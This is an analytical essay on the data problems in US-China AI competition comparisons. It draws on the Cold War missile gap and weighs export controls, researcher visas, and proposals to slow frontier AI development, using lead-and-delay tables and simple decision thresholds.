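The best-documented case of overestimation from poor data comes from the Cold War. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence agencies tried to work out how many intercontinental missiles it would soon have. They had little direct evidence, because U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country and stopped flying over it after Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. Analysts estimated what Soviet factories could produce if the government gave missiles priority,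 and some early estimates reached 500 within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the high estimates by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By then the United States had begun to recover film from its Corona satellites, which could photograph far more territory than the U-2 and led to large changes in the official estimates of Soviet missiles.

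| Source | Soviet intercontinental missile launchers |
|---|---|
| National Intelligence Estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| National Intelligence Estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Usual count by later historians | About 4 |

The June estimate also recorded disagreements. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a larger American missile force, gave a higher figure than the others, while the Army and Navy thought the Soviet Union had only a few launchers. The low estimate, which was available to officials, was right. A published range would have helped more than the agreed figure.

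This supports Baker's and MERICS's worry about worst cases, and to some extent it supports people who distrust official claims. But leaving Soviet missiles out of the comparison would have made no sense, and the remedy was a new way to count them. Later in the 1960s, American estimates erred in the other direction, repeatedly predicting fewer new missiles than the Soviet Union went on to deploy, a pattern the strategist Albert Wohlstetter documented in the 1970s. Analysts who have just corrected a large overestimate may be slow to believe the next increase.

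The analogy has limits. An analyst can learn most of what they want to know about a missile launcher from a satellite image. Epoch AI can estimate the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger from the buildings and cooling equipment visible in an image, but it can't tell whether Huawei is using the centre to train a leading model or whether half the chips are idle.

### What race rhetoric can do

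In their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh separated the dangers of AI race rhetoric from those of an actual race and those of one side winning. A real race could lead developers to skimp on safety and could raise the risk of conflict. The rhetoric can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes open discussion of AI's purposes harder and a country told it is in a race may start racing. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh suggested presenting AI as a shared project with benefits for everyone.

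Chatham House later extended the argument to country indexes. Many governments have made a higher rank a policy goal, and some indexes encourage this. If gaining an advantage seems urgent enough, a government may skip ethical safeguards, or adopt them only as a way of getting ahead.

ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first. Chinese policy documents from the same year fit this reading fairly well. For example, the State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines set targets for the use of AI, including more than 70% penetration of AI agents and devices by 2027. But a 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and a secret programme would not appear in either document.

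Better data could make an AI race more dangerous, according to *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, teams choose how much effort to put into safety, which slows them down, and the winner's choice determines the risk of disaster. The more the teams know about their own and each other's progress, the greater the average danger. A team far ahead can be careful without losing its lead, but one that sees a rival just behind will cut safety to stay in front. The model leaves out negotiation, in which each side needs to know what the other is doing, so it is weak evidence against collecting data for a joint agreement and a better argument against publishing monthly rankings.

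Some Chinese engineers describe the same pressure. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his skills within a year. Liu wrote that if he slacked off or sabotaged training, other companies would carry on, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI cheap and open. His post is evidence against the idea that only Americans feel they are responding to someone else's race, though one engineer's post cannot establish what the Chinese government intends.

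### Output compared with use

Jeffrey Ding thinks the usual comparisons overstate China's technological power even when their data is complete. *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* distinguishes a country's capacity to invent from its capacity to spread inventions through its economy. Papers, patents and leading models measure the capacity to invent, but long-run growth depends more on spreading inventions, because a technology like electricity or computing raises productivity only when ordinary firms use it.

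In Ding's historical examples, observers overrated the Soviet Union in the decades after the Second World War because its research output was large, although its factories were slow to adopt new methods. By the same measure, they would have underrated the United States in the late nineteenth century, when European science was ahead but American firms adopted technology widely. Ding finds that China does much better on indicators of innovation than on indicators of diffusion.

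When applied to AI, Ding's argument depends on the figures with the worst Chinese coverage. Microsoft's estimates support him, since they show a lower rate of use in China than in the United States, but the official Chinese count of registered uses could support the opposite conclusion. Fudan University adds that China accounted for 54.4% of new industrial robots worldwide, and that the United States ranked only 24th in adoption of generative AI. Ding's criticism of comparisons that stop at output is well supported, but the size of China's deficit in AI use is uncertain, and better data on use could strengthen or overturn his conclusion.

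### Would the decision change within the bounds?

A policy-maker usually needs to know only whether the decision would change anywhere between the lowest and highest plausible values, rather than the exact figure. Checking this requires knowing the quantity the decision depends on, its bounds, and the threshold at which a different choice would become better.

Suppose a government would fund a new laboratory only if China's share of some field exceeded 30%. If the bounds on that share are 35% and 50%, it can fund the laboratory now, and buying more precise data would waste money. If they are 20% and 50%, it should either pay for better data or look for a policy that works whether the share is above or below 30%, such as a smaller laboratory with room to expand.

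When nobody can name a threshold, the figure probably adds little to the argument, which rests on something else. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes a related complaint about claims that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous. He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination. Without answers to any of these questions, such a claim has no threshold to test.

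### Chip export controls

Supporters of export controls often begin their case with the American lead in computing power. Anthropic calls this lead "substantial" and describes computing power as the most important ingredient in frontier models. The premise holds because the United States is far ahead even at the highest estimate of China's share.

The case for export controls requires more than evidence that the US is ahead. Chhabra (2025), by then working for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. This is a causal claim, and even a perfect count of China's chips would not prove it. Proving it would require knowing how much further behind Chinese models are because of the controls, and how much faster Huawei has grown because its customers could not buy from Nvidia.

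Opposite news has also led to calls for the same policy. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic urged tighter controls in July 2026 because Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap by training on the outputs of American models without permission. After DeepSeek's releases, Amodei had called the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". If chips decide how fast China advances, controls could make sense whether the gap is wide or narrow. But then neither a strong nor a weak Chinese showing is evidence for the policy, and its supporters should say what would count against it.

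The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces much of the current US system of controls to the idea of governing AI through computing power, and says many American policy-makers believe that the first country to reach human-level AI will win permanently. Someone who rejects that belief could accept every chip estimate and still oppose the controls.

The missing data does matter a great deal for enforcement. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei, in his September essay, asked Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. If Chinese companies legally owned about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Epoch AI's range for smuggling implies that smuggled chips made up 21% to 59% of legal and smuggled computing power combined. An enforcement programme that is good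 value at the top of that range could be poor value at the bottom. There is no credible upper bound for remote use, so requiring cloud providers to report it would be a sensible step before restricting it.

### Immigration rules for researchers

Most visa decisions do not depend on whether the United States has more AI researchers than China, which remains unsettled. A government that wants more talent has reason to admit good researchers whether it ranks first or second.

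A proposal to keep Chinese researchers out depends on a different figure, the share of those admitted who later leave. In the Carnegie sample, 87 of 100 stayed. Given the confidence interval, between about four and eleven stayed for each one who left. Excluding the whole group would benefit the United States only if each departure harmed the country more than the work of at least four researchers who stayed helped it.

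That could be true of particular people, such as Moonshot AI's founder. But nobody can identify such people at the visa interview, and some would have built companies in China anyway. The interval also covers only sampling error, and the sample is a weak guide to students who are choosing now. For them, the useful statistics would be the share of each year's Chinese graduates who go abroad and the share still there five years later. Official Chinese figures might help supply the first.

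### Slowing frontier development

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that AI companies slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. It called for independent evaluators inside companies, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for US legislation, including a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei rejected a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

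Much of the argument depends on that premise, which combines two separate questions, how long the American lead is and whether China would keep going if the United States slowed down.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives figures for testing the first claim. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how long several measures would delay two milestones: AI that can fully automate AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Its median estimates are that a 60–90 day waiting period would delay the research milestone by about two months and the white-collar milestone by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

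The table subtracts these delays from three possible leads, assuming that China does not slow down at all. The eight-month lead is CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The same gap in ability would be a four-month lead if American models improved twice as fast. The one-month lead stands in for Fudan University's near parity.

| Measure in the United States | Delay | Lead left from 8 months | Lead left from 4 months | Lead left from 1 month |
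|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying one training run by six weeks | 2–3 days | 7.9 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 14-day waiting period | 2–4 weeks | 7 to 7.5 | 3 to 3.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 60–90 day waiting period | 2–5 months | 3 to 6 | −1 to 2 | −4 to −1 |
| Three-year slowdown | 36 months | −28 | −32 | −35 |

Anthropic has already adopted the two mildest measures, the second as an experiment, and they leave the United States ahead or level in every column. Better data on Chinese models could change the answer only for the 60–90 day period. A slowdown of several years would use up any of these leads. Lifland believes making the risks very small would take that long, so he concludes an international agreement is probably necessary. That conclusion depends on how long safety research will take, so uncertainty about China's exact position does not weaken it.

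The calculation treats the two countries as independent, which Anthropic's own complaint about copying contradicts. If a fraction f of China's pace depends on using American models, a delay of D months in the United States also holds China back, and

remaining lead = original lead − (1 − f) × D

If the lead is four months, the delay is five months and f is 0.5, the United States would still be one and a half months ahead. Supporters of a slowdown therefore have an interest in measuring f. So do opponents such as Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, because a slowdown would help China less if Chinese companies had less to copy. Comparisons of public models may also miss a great deal, because American companies have unreleased models and Chinese companies may too.

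### Would China slow down as well?

Lifland and Amodei propose different plans, but each depends on a guess about how China would respond. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, and then negotiate. He would resume only if talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible. Amodei would pursue talks while keeping the chip controls and widening the American lead.

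Let p be the probability that China joins a slowdown, B the benefit if it does, and C the cost if it does not. Going first is worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (B + C)

If being overtaken would be three times as bad as a joint slowdown would be good, p has to exceed 75%. If the ratio is reversed, p only has to exceed 25%. A short first step has a low C because the existing lead covers the lost time, so it can be worth trying at a much lower p than a long pause.

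No dataset gives p, and Chinese statements narrow it only slightly. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, asked about Amodei's essay, called for all parties to work together and warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The commerce ministry was harsher, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". An editorial in the state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

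Chinese experts focused on what they saw as a contradiction. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) reprinted an interview in which the technology commentator Xiang Ligang told the Global Times that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while seeking to widen the American lead. In the same article, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, thought such warnings turn an ordinary company into "strategic infrastructure" and raise its valuation, though he added that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

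A newspaper controlled by the Chinese state chose these experts, so their agreement doesn't show how widely their view is held in China. Their criticism may still be right, and Amodei's commercial interest does not make him wrong. More importantly, none of these statements addresses what China would do if American companies slowed down and the chip controls stayed in place. The objections are mostly to the controls, so American officials could learn more by asking about the controls and a slowdown separately.

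Actions provide a little more evidence. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Washington summit in late September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xi also said that AI must develop under human control. But an incident channel does not commit either country to slow down. The account of the agreement also came from the White House, and Beijing did not immediately comment on it, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

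The probability p may also change. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) argues that people worried about AI need to make China "properly scared" of it too. If he is right, p depends partly on whether Chinese leaders find the evidence of danger convincing. Tests by Chinese institutions would probably persuade them more than an American executive's essay, especially one that also asks for tighter controls on their country.

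### Separating influence from coincidence

When a decision follows a comparison, the timing alone is weak evidence that the comparison caused it. Stronger evidence would be an official record that gives a figure from the comparison as a reason, a participant's account of how the figure affected the choice, or a decision that changed when the figure did.

The missile gap passes only part of this test. Kennedy used it to win votes, and early in 1961 he asked Congress for more missiles. But his administration kept building after the estimate of Soviet missiles fell sharply that September, and it eventually settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The false estimate helped make the build-up popular, but the record does not show that it determined the number of missiles.

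American policy on Chinese students is a clearer case of a decision that changed independently of the data. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, including those of students in critical fields. In August, Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. No new count of researchers explains the change. Trump spoke instead about relations with China and the finances of American colleges.

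The summit agreement came two weeks after Amodei's first essay, in which he called for coordination with China. But before the summit, reporters already expected Trump and Xi to discuss AI governance. Amodei applauded the agreement but did not take credit for it. Without a record from inside either government, the timing is weak evidence that he influenced the agreement.

The documented reasons for export controls are mostly about how the technology could be used. When the Commerce Department introduced its main chip restrictions in October 2022, it cited military systems, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance. Those concerns don't depend on China's place in any ranking. It is hard to find a clear example of an AI index changing a government's China policy, and people who warn about the political effects of bad rankings should look for one. The documented effects are more modest. For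 example, within days of a talent ranking's release, Indian newspapers were reporting it without mentioning that it excluded China.

### Paying for better data

Public money could close some of the gaps. The US government sold translated foreign news and reports to libraries through World News Connection until it ended the service in 2013. A successor covering science and technology, like the centre that Chhabra, Hannas, Murdick and Puglisi proposed, could buy licences, sample Chinese journals and publish coverage rates that every index could use. Twenty analysts who read Chinese would cost $4 million a year at an assumed $200,000 each, many times the likely cost of machine-translating ETO's Chinese records.

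The larger risks of a public centre are harder to budget for. Reports, unconfirmed by China, that American think tanks' work contributed to Beijing's data restrictions suggest that publishing findings from an open source can help to close it. Epoch AI hides the names of Chinese clusters for this reason. The centre would need to decide which findings to release in full and which only as totals. Asking Chinese colleagues for records could also put them at legal risk. Chinese institutions would have more reason to refuse access if an intelligence agency ran the centre, so a university or statistical agency would be a better host.

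Shared reporting standards would take less effort. Publishers of AI comparisons could agree to state how they treat Hong Kong, papers with authors from several countries, and papers with no listed country, and to report computing power by location, owner and user. Western publishers could do this without Chinese help. Getting companies to report their computing power the same way would be much harder, because chip counts are commercially sensitive everywhere and reporting smuggled chips would reveal a crime. If only American companies complied, coverage of the United States would rise and China's measured share would fall. Such a standard should therefore come with an estimate of which companies have not complied.

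Joint evaluation is the option with the most support on both sides. Fudan University considers how to assess frontier models objectively one of the few questions on which China, the United States and Europe could reach substantial agreement. As a modest first step, an American and a Chinese institute could each run the same public test on the same downloadable model, in English and Chinese, and compare their scores. This would require no access to confidential information. If the scores differed, the institutes would learn something about their methods before either drew conclusions about the other country's models. Tests of cyberattack and biological weapons capabilities would have to come later, because the questions themselves can help an attacker.

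None of this would verify that either country had slowed down. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reviews methods for verifying a slowdown, including some that one country could use without the other's cooperation. Amodei regards evaluators with employee-like access as the key to checking any company's commitments. Under a treaty that relied on such evaluators, China would have to admit inspectors whom its companies have never had to accept, and the United States would have to make it possible for Chinese officials to trust what inspectors found in American laboratories.
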